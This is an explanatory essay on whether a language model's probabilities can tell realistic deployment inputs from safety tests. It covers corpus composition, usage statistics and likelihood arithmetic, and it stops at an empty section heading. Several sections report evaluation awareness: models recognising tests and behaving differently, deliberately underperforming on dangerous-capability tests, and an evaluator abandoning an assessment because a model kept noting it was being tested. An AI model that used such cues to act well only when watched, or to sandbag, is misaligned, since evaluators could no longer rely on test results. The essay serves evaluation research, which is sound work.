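# Can a language model's own probabilities tell us which inputs are realistic deployment conditions?

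## The question and the probabilities a model can supply

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the words that actually appear gives a probability for a whole text, including a message that someone sends to the model. A chat model can also answer questions about a conversation, so a researcher can ask it how likely the conversation is to come from real use. Researchers treat both numbers as measures of realism and use them to build safety tests that resemble ordinary use, search for rare failures, monitor live traffic for strange inputs, and study whether models notice tests.

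All of these uses infer that an input is realistic in deployment, meaning real use by people and other software, because the model assigns it a high probability. Whether this inference is sound depends on which probability the researcher uses and what "realistic" must mean for the task.

### Why a test has to resemble use

People run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe the central assumption behind benchmarks as the idea that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary deployment. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) divides this inference into three requirements. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from noise. Passing it has to reflect more than familiarity with its particular prompts. The test inputs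 also have to represent the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs a model receives in real use and how often each one arrives. Kaur calls this last requirement distributional validity, and a measure of realism is one way to check it.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) puts the point more strongly, saying that the deployment distribution defines the population to which an evaluation's claim applies. In its example of automated driving, engineers who test a car on certain roads in certain weather have a result about those conditions, and they need evidence from snow to make a claim about driving in snow.

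Tests of language models often depart from realistic deployment conditions on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists three reasons why test results predict real use badly. Test suites are too narrow to cover everything people do with a model. Their prompts are unrepresentative, because testers write or select ones that are likely to provoke failures. And models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Better sampling would do much to fix the first two problems. It would help less with the third, because a model can still take a prompt for a test even if a user might well have sent the same words.

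Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being tested and act on the answer, a tendency that is harder to measure. Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse in tests than it really is. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, saying that the model remarked on being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

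### A prompt scored by hand

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

p(x) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The data are 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, an early dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The model predicts each word from only the word before it, using probabilities calculated from counts. For example, "want" follows "i" in 827 of 2,533 cases, so p(want | i) is 0.33. The model gives these probabilities for the query "i want english food", and the last column shows the surprisals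 calculated from them.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| i, at the start | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want, after "i" | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| english, after "want" | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food, after "english" | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| end of sentence, after "food" | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Whole query | 0.000031 | 15.0 |

The product in the last row is the input likelihood, p(x), which is the probability that the model assigns to the input text. Surprisal, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability. Less probable text has higher surprisal, and the surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. Here the average is 3 bits over five tokens, so the perplexity is about 8, the same as if the model gave equal probability to eight tokens at every step. Text that the model predicts well has low perplexity.

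Replacing "english" with "chinese" makes the query six times as probable, raising its likelihood to 0.00019 and lowering its surprisal to 12.4 bits and its perplexity to about 5.5. Jurafsky and Martin read differences of this sort as partly cultural, because more people were looking for Chinese food. Likelihood partly reflects demand in this toy case because the counts come from the same kind of query that the service received. But the evidence is limited. A probability of 0.0011 after a word that occurs 927 times amounts to a single occurrence of "want english", and that one occurrence determines about two-thirds of the original query's surprisal. A modern model learns mostly from text that nobody typed into a chat assistant, so its likelihoods lack this direct connection to use.

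Likelihood falls as a text gets longer, whatever the text is about. Two queries like the one above, placed one after the other and treated as independent, have a total surprisal of 30 bits, which is a probability of about one in a billion, but their perplexity is still 8. Researchers often prefer perplexity for this reason, but because it is adjusted for length, it doesn't measure how often the text turns up.

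The other property is that likelihood and perplexity depend on the model as well as the text, so a text is improbable only relative to a particular model. Jurafsky and Martin report three models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which used zero, one and two preceding words to predict each word. Their perplexities on the same test text were 962, 170 and 109.

### Four numbers under one name

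"The model's probability" can mean any of four quantities. One is the input likelihood just computed, which concerns the text as a whole and involves no question about where the text came from.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a text under one model or distribution divided by its probability under another. Many features that make a text improbable, such as length, unusual names or a long string of digits, do so under any model, so their effects largely cancel in the division. What remains is how much better the text fits one source than the other. The ratio's usefulness depends on whether the two models represent the right sources, such as real traffic and test prompts.

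The deployment verdict, P(deployment given x), is the probability a model gives that input x comes from real use and not from a test. Researchers obtain it in several ways. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe a version in which they ask for a classification and read the probabilities of the answer tokens. Li and colleagues append several closed questions to a transcript, one at a time, and count the answers:

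P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where v is 1 if the answer to a question amounts to "evaluation" and 0 if it amounts to "deployment". The deployment verdict is one minus this. They use at most five questions per model, so the score can take at most six values. It is a share of questions, and nothing in its construction makes it a share of conversations, although the notation invites that reading. When it comes from answer tokens, the verdict is a next-token probability just as the entries in the table above are, but it is the probability of a word such as "deployment" *after* the text and a question about it. A model can find a text very surprising and still give a confident verdict that a real person wrote it. Typing errors and private jargon do precisely this.

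A comparative version of the verdict, the realism win rate, is now common. It is the share of pairs in which a judge model rates a test transcript as more realistic than a transcript from real use. A rate of 50% means that the judge does no better than chance. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses this measure for tests of coding assistants.

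Finally there is the probability of the model's own reply, p(y | x), where y is the reply and x the input. It has no bearing on how often x arrives. The two meet in the quantity that safety evaluators usually want, the rate of some bad behaviour in deployment:

rate = sum over all inputs x of (frequency of x in deployment) × (probability of a bad reply to x)

Williams and colleagues keep the factors separate. They sample conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The frequencies come from the traffic log, so the model supplies only the replies. A researcher without the log has to get the frequencies from somewhere else, and may be tempted to take them from the model too.

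### What arrives, and what the model takes it for

"Realistic" has two meanings here, and they need different evidence. The first is how often an input arrives in deployment, which depends on users and their software and which anyone with the logs can count. The second is whether the model believes the input is real, where "believes" is shorthand for whatever internal estimate of its situation affects its behaviour.

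A model can fail to recognize real inputs as real. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify real ChatGPT conversations, it labeled 5.38% of them as evaluations. Many of these seem to have been users informally testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which do look like exams. Kissane and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts that both came from real use, and it consistently ranked harmful requests as less realistic than routine coding sessions.

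Telling the model that it is in deployment does not settle its estimate either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions stated that they were talking to real users still indicated an evaluation in 15% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the style of the prompt. (These were experiments, so the suspicion was hardly a mistake.)

Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. A forecast of how many conversations per million will go wrong needs the frequencies. A test for a model that might behave well only under observation needs the model to believe the input is real, even if such inputs are very rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Evaluators have good reason to construct such a case, provided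 the model doesn't believe it is a test. So an input can be rare and still be a realistic test, and a measure that penalises rarity itself will steer evaluators away from the situations they worry about most.

Belief is also the harder of the two to observe. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted remarks about being in a test as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness. They treat its success at telling tests from real use when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its predecessor when asked (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

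### From likelihood to the chance that an input is real

Bayes' rule connects the likelihoods with the probability that an input comes from deployment. Write D for deployment and T for tests.

P(D | x) = P(D) p(x | D) / [ P(D) p(x | D) + P(T) p(x | T) ]

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that x is real equal the odds before anyone has read x, multiplied by the likelihood ratio p(x | D) / p(x | T). Kaur uses the same arithmetic to ask how far a clean test result should shift the odds between a safer and a more dangerous model.

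Suppose 99% of the inputs a model receives come from deployment and 1% come from tests. Prompt A might be a muddled request about the user's own spreadsheet. Prompt B might be a famous exam question, which students occasionally paste in and test suites routinely include.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under deployment | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ |
| Probability under tests | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻²² |
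| Likelihood ratio | 1,024 | 1/256 |
| Overall probability | 0.99 × 2⁻⁴⁰ | 3.55 × 2⁻³⁰ |
| Chance that it is real | 99.999% | 28% |

The odds that B came from deployment start at 99 to 1. B is 256 times more probable under tests, so the odds fall to 99/256, or about 0.39 to 1, which is a probability of 28%. For A, the odds rise to about 101,000 to 1. But B is about 3,700 times more probable than A overall, so an evaluator who ranked the two by input likelihood would pick B as the realistic one, even though any given copy of B is probably a test.

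In the table, B is still 1,024 times more probable than A under deployment alone, so real users send B far more often. An evaluator who wants to cover common requests should therefore include B, while one who wants a prompt that a well-informed reader would take for real should prefer A. Both could reasonably say they want realism, but no single score can serve them both.

The answer for B also depends heavily on what share of all inputs are tests. If tests were one input in 10,000, B would have a 98% chance of being real. If they were half of all inputs, as they roughly are in many research datasets, the chance would be 0.4%. The text and its two likelihoods are the same in both cases. The prompt doesn't give the share of tests, so a model judging whether B is real has to get it from elsewhere.

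A better language model could not get around this by estimating the overall probability more accurately. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives a general argument for why. It writes the joint distribution of observed data o and a hidden attribute z as p(o) × q(z | o). Any choice of q leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged, so even perfect knowledge of p(o) cannot single out one q. The paper discusses systems that infer traits such as diligence from employment records, but the argument also applies if o is the text and z its origin. A perfect model of the whole mixture would assign B a probability of 3.55 × 2⁻³⁰ whether every copy of B were real or every copy were a test. Text labeled with its origin would help distinguish these cases, but more text of the same kind would not.

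### What a valid measure has to do

A measure of realism should give the more realistic of two inputs the higher score. Li and colleagues report this property as AUROC, which for their score is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher P(eval) than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no cut-off point and does not depend on the proportions of the two classes. This is useful because their collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts does not resemble any service's actual traffic. Good ranking is enough for an evaluator who wants to choose the more realistic of two drafts of a test.

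Anyone who wants to use the probabilities themselves, rather than just the ranking of inputs, needs them to be calibrated: of all the inputs to which a model gives a 90% chance of being real, nine in ten should be real. Halving every probability would leave a perfect ranking unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction for their forecasts of misbehaviour, and call predicting the rate a more ambitious goal than predicting the direction of a change. Kissane and colleagues used paired comparisons partly because it is unclear how well calibrated models are when asked whether a transcript is realistic. The right answer for prompt B moves from 0.4% to 98% with the share of tests, so a model whose probabilities are calibrated on a research dataset will generally be miscalibrated on live traffic.

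The measure also has to keep working when someone optimises against it. A model that wrongly approves only one artificial prompt in a hundred as real is an excellent filter for prompts written without the filter in mind. But an auditor, a model that plays the user and the environment in order to test another model (the target), could write a hundred artificial drafts and keep one that passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad draft passes, and the auditor will keep it *because* the measure is wrong about it. The harder the auditor searches, the more the surviving inputs depend on the measure's errors.

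Evaluators already search in this way. Ahlqvist and colleagues have the auditor produce several candidates for each message and let a copy of the target choose the one that looks most like deployment. Another copy then judges the realism win rate of the finished transcript. A higher rate could mean that the test is more realistic or that it better fits what the target overlooks. In one comparison, they picked the most realistic of many finished transcripts using one set of real conversations and computed the reported score using another. This keeps lucky pairings from inflating the score, but it cannot expose a blind spot shared by the copies that select and score. To find one, an evaluator needs a different judge or, better, a record of where the transcripts came from.

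## How often things are written about and how often users send them

A language model gets most of its probabilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text called a corpus. Ideally developers would fit the true distribution of naturally occurring language, but they have no access to it. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual substitute. Developers take a very large sample of text, assume that it represents the true distribution, and minimise the model's cross-entropy on it, which is the average surprisal of the sampled text. If q(x) is the frequency of text x in the corpus and p(x) is the model's probability, then

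cross-entropy = − sum over x of q(x) log₂ p(x) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the corpus, which training cannot change. The relative entropy, D(q ‖ p), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies, and is zero only when the two are equal. So the better pretraining works, the closer a text's input likelihood comes to its frequency *in the corpus*. The likelihood would also approach the text's frequency in deployment if the corpus contained texts in the same proportions as users send them.

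### Where a corpus gets its proportions

Most training text comes from the web, and open research mostly uses crawls from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and by format. The small classifiers used for sorting agreed with the large model they imitated on more than 90% of the pages where that model was confident. Personal blogs supply 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. Formats built around questions and answers are rare. Q&A forums and customer support pages each supply 0.8%, and FAQ pages 0.4%. Topics are spread more evenly, from entertainment at 8.1% and politics at 7.9% down to software development at about 2%.

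How often something is written about depends first on who publishes. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) estimates that roughly half of the tokens in each of three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, come from the websites of organisations and individuals. Readership doesn't affect these counts, so a company's 10,000 product descriptions contribute 10,000 documents even if nobody reads them, and a recipe that a million people cook from contributes one.

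Corpus frequencies also depend on which sites allow crawlers. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens on sites that fully blocked at least one major AI crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sites it reached 20% to 33%, and news sites blocked the most. *Consent in Crisis* suggests that crawls that respect these blocks may shift from news, social media and forums towards organisation and shop sites. Forums are about the closest the open web has to a record of people asking for help, so that shift would make corpora less like real use.

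Developers then discard most of what they crawl. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens, and filtering and deduplication left about an eighth of them. Deduplication makes training more efficient by removing repeated documents, but it also removes some of the frequency information that a realism measure needs. Real users often send the same or nearly the same message, such as a greeting, a homework question assigned to a whole class, or a template filled in with different names. Even if the raw data contained all of these messages, deduplication would collapse the exact copies.

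Quality filters change the proportions again. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that scores pages for educational value, raises science and technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 15.8% and cuts entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. Wettig and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without it, then measured perplexity on the same held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 without the filter and 14.7 with it, a difference of about 0.28 bits per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 28 bits, so training on the filtered pages makes a typical passage of that length around 280 million times less probable.

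Some developers also deliberately set the proportions of topics in the corpus. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would make the correct answers to a benchmark most probable. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best mixture was 26.3% science and technology, over six times its natural share, and 0.1% sports, down from 7.3%. Mixtures chosen for MMLU and a second benchmark together raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%. A developer who wants a capable model therefore has good reason to change the corpus's natural proportions, which also changes the probabilities the model learns.

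Finally, a model has seen nothing written after its corpus's cutoff date, and usage keeps changing, sometimes within days. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), on how people use the company's Claude models, found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A model with fixed weights gives a tax question with no surrounding context the same input likelihood all year. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make or analyse images and other media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

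### People leave out the ordinary

Even a complete copy of everything ever published would give a skewed picture of the world, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what their readers already take for granted. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called this distortion reporting bias. They questioned the assumption, common among researchers who extracted facts from text, that people write about actions, outcomes and properties about as often as these occur.

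According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", presumably because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it isn't yellow. Suppose a corpus contains six green bananas for every four yellow ones. A model that gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "yellow" 0.4 before "banana" has an average surprisal of 0.97 bits on the colour word, the lowest possible. A model that instead used the proportions in a fruit shop, say 10% green and 90% yellow, would average 2.05 bits. Pretraining would therefore move its probabilities away from the shop's proportions and towards the corpus's.

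Paik and colleagues tested for this effect in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) by comparing the colours that language models predicted for objects with the colours people perceive and with the colours mentioned in text. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with human perception. They did worst on objects that have a single typical colour, whose colour writers have least reason to mention. On average, the models amplified the bias in the text by 5.23% for these objects and by 6.26% for objects with a few usual colours. For objects that can be any colour, they reduced it very slightly.

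Those models are old, and colour is one of the easier cases. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, which studies models trained on images and captions, explains that "yellow" means much the same thing for any object. A model can therefore combine what it has learned about yellow things and about bananas, even if it rarely sees the two words together. Relations in time are harder to combine this way, because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam. Only about 0.2% of the captions express such relations, and the bias does more lasting damage for them than for colour.

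Such progress doesn't help with input likelihood, though. A model that answers "yellow" when asked what color bananas are has overcome reporting bias in its knowledge, but it should still assign a higher probability to "green banana" than to "yellow banana", because writers use "green banana" more. A stronger model can answer questions about the world correctly and still reproduce the bias more exactly in its likelihoods.

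What people write about AI also differs from how they use it. A *Harvard Business Review* article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's logs and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Confiding in a chatbot gives people more to post about than asking it to shorten an email.

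### Records of what users send

Researchers outside the AI companies rely mainly on two public collections of chatbot conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations from people who consented in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million conversations from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models and up to 210,000 internet addresses.

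WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both over-represent the kind of person who finds the sites where they were collected. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing them, revealed a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later release, WildChat-4.8M, with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The WildChat conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users, and the later months contained huge spikes of near-identical templates for jobs such as translation, which look like the output of programs. They warn that results derived from WildChat may not carry over to the average user. This warning applies to a good deal of work, since researchers have used WildChat both to train models and to build benchmarks.

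AI companies can sample their own traffic. Chatterji and colleagues drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3%, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. These three categories still led in August 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues this work and covers messages up to September 2026. It includes only plans that individuals manage, which excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably under-represent business and technical use. The sample also omits declared minors and people who opted out of having their data used for training (OpenAI, 2026).

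Anthropic's Economic Index grew out of Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise and group conversations so that staff see only aggregates. In the June 2026 edition, the most common outputs of Claude conversations were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An earlier edition, Anthropic (2026), covered one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up only 19% of Claude.ai traffic that week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

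All of the company figures come from automated classifiers, and the categories differ between companies. None of these sources gives the frequency of an individual input, which p(x) would have to match, but the shares they give for broad groups of inputs are enough for a rough comparison.

### The same categories in a corpus and in use

Creative writing and programming appear in both the corpus data and the usage data. The table combines corpus shares from Wettig and colleagues with usage figures from Hicke and Tomlinson, Chatterji and colleagues, and The Decoder. The WildChat and Copilot rows cover users who were active on ten days or fewer.

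| Source of text | Share of | Creative writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Common Crawl | tokens | 1.9% | about 2% |
| WildChat | conversations | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | conversations | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ChatGPT, individual plans, 2025 | messages | – | 4.2% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | conversations | – | 35% |

The table compares shares of tokens with shares of conversations, and a long story counts for more in tokens, so small differences mean little. The different units are less likely to explain the large differences. Creative writing is eleven times as common in WildChat as in the corpus, and *Consent in Crisis* found a similar mismatch in its own comparison. In that paper, GPT-4o labeled 1,000 WildChat conversations and found creative requests in over 30% of them. Sexual role-play alone made up 12% of recorded interactions. By contrast, sexual and other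 sensitive content appeared on fewer than 1% of the major web domains, and developers deliberately remove much of that material.

The usage figures also differ from one another. Copilot's share of creative writing is much closer to the web corpus's than to WildChat's. Programming is about eight times as common on Claude.ai as on ChatGPT. Part of that gap may come from definitions. In Anthropic's June report, which sorts conversations by what Claude produced and also includes its office agent, code and technical work make up about a sixth of the total. But programmers also choose their tools, so different services probably receive different mixes. A deployment distribution is specific to a product and a period. One pretrained model can power both a coding agent and a companion app, but its single set of input likelihoods cannot match the traffic of both.

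### Traffic that nobody publishes

The comparison so far concerns messages that people type into a chat window, but a growing share of what models receive has no real counterpart on the public web.

Private material is the simplest case of text that users often send but rarely publish. *Trust No Bot* (2024) detected personal information in over 70% of the WildChat queries it examined, even though the dataset's creators had already removed some. People paste in their own contracts, medical letters and half-finished essays. The web contains examples of each genre, but mostly finished ones that someone was willing to make public.

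Office tasks are also common in use but rarely written about. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* describes 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, an agent that works on users' files. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business process and operations, which includes merging scattered updates into one report, building onboarding checklists and reconciling spreadsheets. Software development made up 9%, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. Companies don't publish the spreadsheets they need to reconcile, and almost nobody writes about doing it.

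In agent sessions, the user's own words are a small part of the input. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that does so in the coding agent Claude Code has one human prompt. The rest of the input is files, search results, error messages and the model's own earlier steps. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It has also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it publishes only statistics about them.

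Automated requests are even further from ordinary prose. Companies' software sends them through an API, and Anthropic found in 2025 that coding and office tasks made up a larger share of its API traffic than of its chat traffic. One program may send the same 500-word instructions a million times, with a different customer record at the end each time. That template can make up more of the deployment distribution than the messages of thousands of human users, but it won't appear in a corpus if its owner keeps it private.

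A model can assign non-zero probability to text that never appears in its corpus, because it generalises from similar text. A private invoice may well be quite predictable to a model trained on other invoices. But the model cannot learn from the corpus that a million private invoices arrive every day.

### Tests as training text

By contrast, people write a lot about safety tests. Researchers publish their prompts, often with full transcripts, so that others can repeat the work. Journalists retell the most alarming scenarios, and readers discuss them in forums. Reporting bias favours unusual events like these, and later web crawls collect the public text about them.

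Deduplication does little to reduce this, because it removes copies but leaves retellings. Suppose 5,000 pages describe, each in its own words, a scenario in which an email assistant learns that its company will shut it down. All 5,000 can survive deduplication. Suppose also that 50,000 people a day ask an assistant to move a column in a spreadsheet, and none of them publishes the request. Pretraining gives the model many chances to learn the names, setting and typical phrases of the shutdown scenario, but few chances to learn the spreadsheet request. The shutdown scenario could therefore have the lower perplexity, although no real company has ever sent it. An evaluator who used likelihood to score realism would then choose a scenario that the model may identify as a test.

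This prediction is based on how developers build corpora, and the size of the effect will vary by scenario. A spreadsheet request is short and made of common words, so it could still easily have the higher total probability. The effect is more worrying for long inputs, because memorising the wording reduces a model's surprisal by a few bits on every token. Researchers can count how often a scenario appears in an open corpus, but only the developer can do this for most commercial models.

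Exam-style benchmarks can affect a model's probabilities more directly, through the choice of training data. Wettig and colleagues chose their training mixtures by how probable each one made the correct answers to benchmark questions. They used MMLU's training questions to keep the test questions out of the process. But both sets contain the same type of question from the same sources, so a mixture that makes one set more predictable will usually do the same for the other, even if no test questions leak into the training data.

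### How much broad topics can tell

A reasonable counterargument is that corpora do contain requests people make in their own words, in comment sections, forums and code. They also contain real conversations with chatbots, which users post online and public datasets such as WildChat include. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 101,989 shared conversations from ChatGPT alone. Some filters favour such text. The DCLM-fasttext filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Wettig and colleagues found that it nearly tripled the share of creative writing, to 5.4%, and more than tripled that of question-and-answer forums, to 2.6%, while cutting product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%. Further training on user turns can bring a model even closer to real requests.

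There is some evidence that this gets broad topics about right, but it is thin. In the table, the two mass-market services, Copilot and ChatGPT, are within a factor of about two and a half of the corpus wherever both have figures, which is respectable for a corpus that nobody designed for the purpose. But the comparison covers only two categories, which the corpus puts almost level, so it is very weak evidence that a full ranking of topics would agree. The match is probably worse for languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, and a corpus filtered for English would under-represent them.

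Topic shares also have a small effect on the likelihood of a particular input. The probability of a text is the probability of its topic multiplied by the probability of the text given that topic. The corpus under-represents creative writing by a factor of eleven relative to WildChat, which lowers the log-probability of a creative prompt by about 3.5 bits. In the restaurant example, the single word "english" lowered it by 9.8 bits. A developer could therefore correct every topic share and rarely change which of two prompts has the higher likelihood.

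Most of the surprisal comes from how the text is written, which is hard to predict from its topic. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the corpus. A model's training pages about software include manuals, announcements and tutorials that their writers revised for readers, while a user with a software problem might send forty lines of broken code and the words "still not working".

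## How accurately models estimate the probability of a whole input

Even a model trained on text that exactly matched a service's real traffic would only estimate how likely each input is. A realism score depends on that estimate being roughly right for a whole message. Most of the evidence that language models assign good probabilities concerns single tokens or large groups of texts, and neither kind guarantees a good estimate for one message.

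### Right on average, wrong in the particular

Pretraining does push a model towards one kind of calibration, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a short argument for why. Take all the texts to which the model assigns more than some cut-off probability, and call this set A. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one again. At s = 1, the cross-entropy (in natural units) changes at the rate

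p(A) − q(A)

where p(A) is the total probability that the model gives to A, and q(A) is A's share of the training distribution. If the two differed, a small change in s would lower the loss. Training should therefore leave them nearly equal in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

But this only concerns the total probability of a group of inputs. Suppose 1,000 messages together make up 1% of traffic, and one of them accounts for half of that while the other 999 share the rest equally. A model that gives each message a probability of 0.001% has the right total, but it underestimates the popular message 500-fold and overestimates each of the others about twofold. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this difference between total and individual probabilities to prove that a calibrated model must make false statements at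 a certain rate about arbitrary facts that its training data doesn't settle.

Multiplying token probabilities also magnifies small errors. If a model overestimates the surprisal of every token by 0.05 bits, its perplexity is only 3.5% too high. Over a 400-token message, the errors add up to 20 bits, so the model's estimate of the message's probability is too low by a factor of about a million.

This calculation assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If they were independent and equally often positive and negative, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1 bit, or a factor of two. An error that affects all messages of the same length equally doesn't change how those messages rank. The damaging errors are systematic ones that differ between kinds of text.

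### An artificial language with known probabilities

Such errors are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore used an artificial language in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence exactly. To create it, they trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the text it generated as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and, for each of 500,000 unseen sentences, compared the new model's log-probability with the true one.

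The new models underestimated the probability of most of the unseen sentences. Some of this is unavoidable, because the average underestimate, in bits, is the relative entropy D(q ‖ p), which is above zero for any imperfect model. But the error also grew more than proportionally as sentences became rarer, and it grew faster with length than expected from the average error per token.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of the size of the error. On held-out sentences of the artificial language, a medium-sized model had an average perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences and 21.6 after training on 30 million, a difference of about 0.23 bits per token. The model trained on less data must therefore have been wrong by at least roughly that much on average, which amounts to a factor of about 26 in the probability of a 20-token sentence. More training data reduced the error, but the improvement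 levelled off before the error reached zero.

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the model must have assigned the missing probability to other strings. To find out which, LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced random tokens up to 30 times in each test sentence and scored the resulting 15 million strings. The model overestimated the probability of heavily damaged sentences and of strings of randomly chosen tokens. So if an unusual but well-formed request and a string of gibberish had the same true probability, the model would tend to give the gibberish a higher score.

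When a model was trained on the same million sentences several times, its error in estimating their probability fell to almost zero by about the fifth pass, for common and rare sentences alike. It still underestimated the probability of unseen sentences from the same language. Repetition in training data could therefore further raise the probability a model assigns to published safety tests relative to private messages.

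These models were small, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the task was in one way easier than modelling English, because the new models had the same architecture as the model that supplied the true probabilities. LeBrun and colleagues also think real language has more structure than their artificial one, and they found larger errors when they made the artificial language more predictable.

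### Drift in long generations

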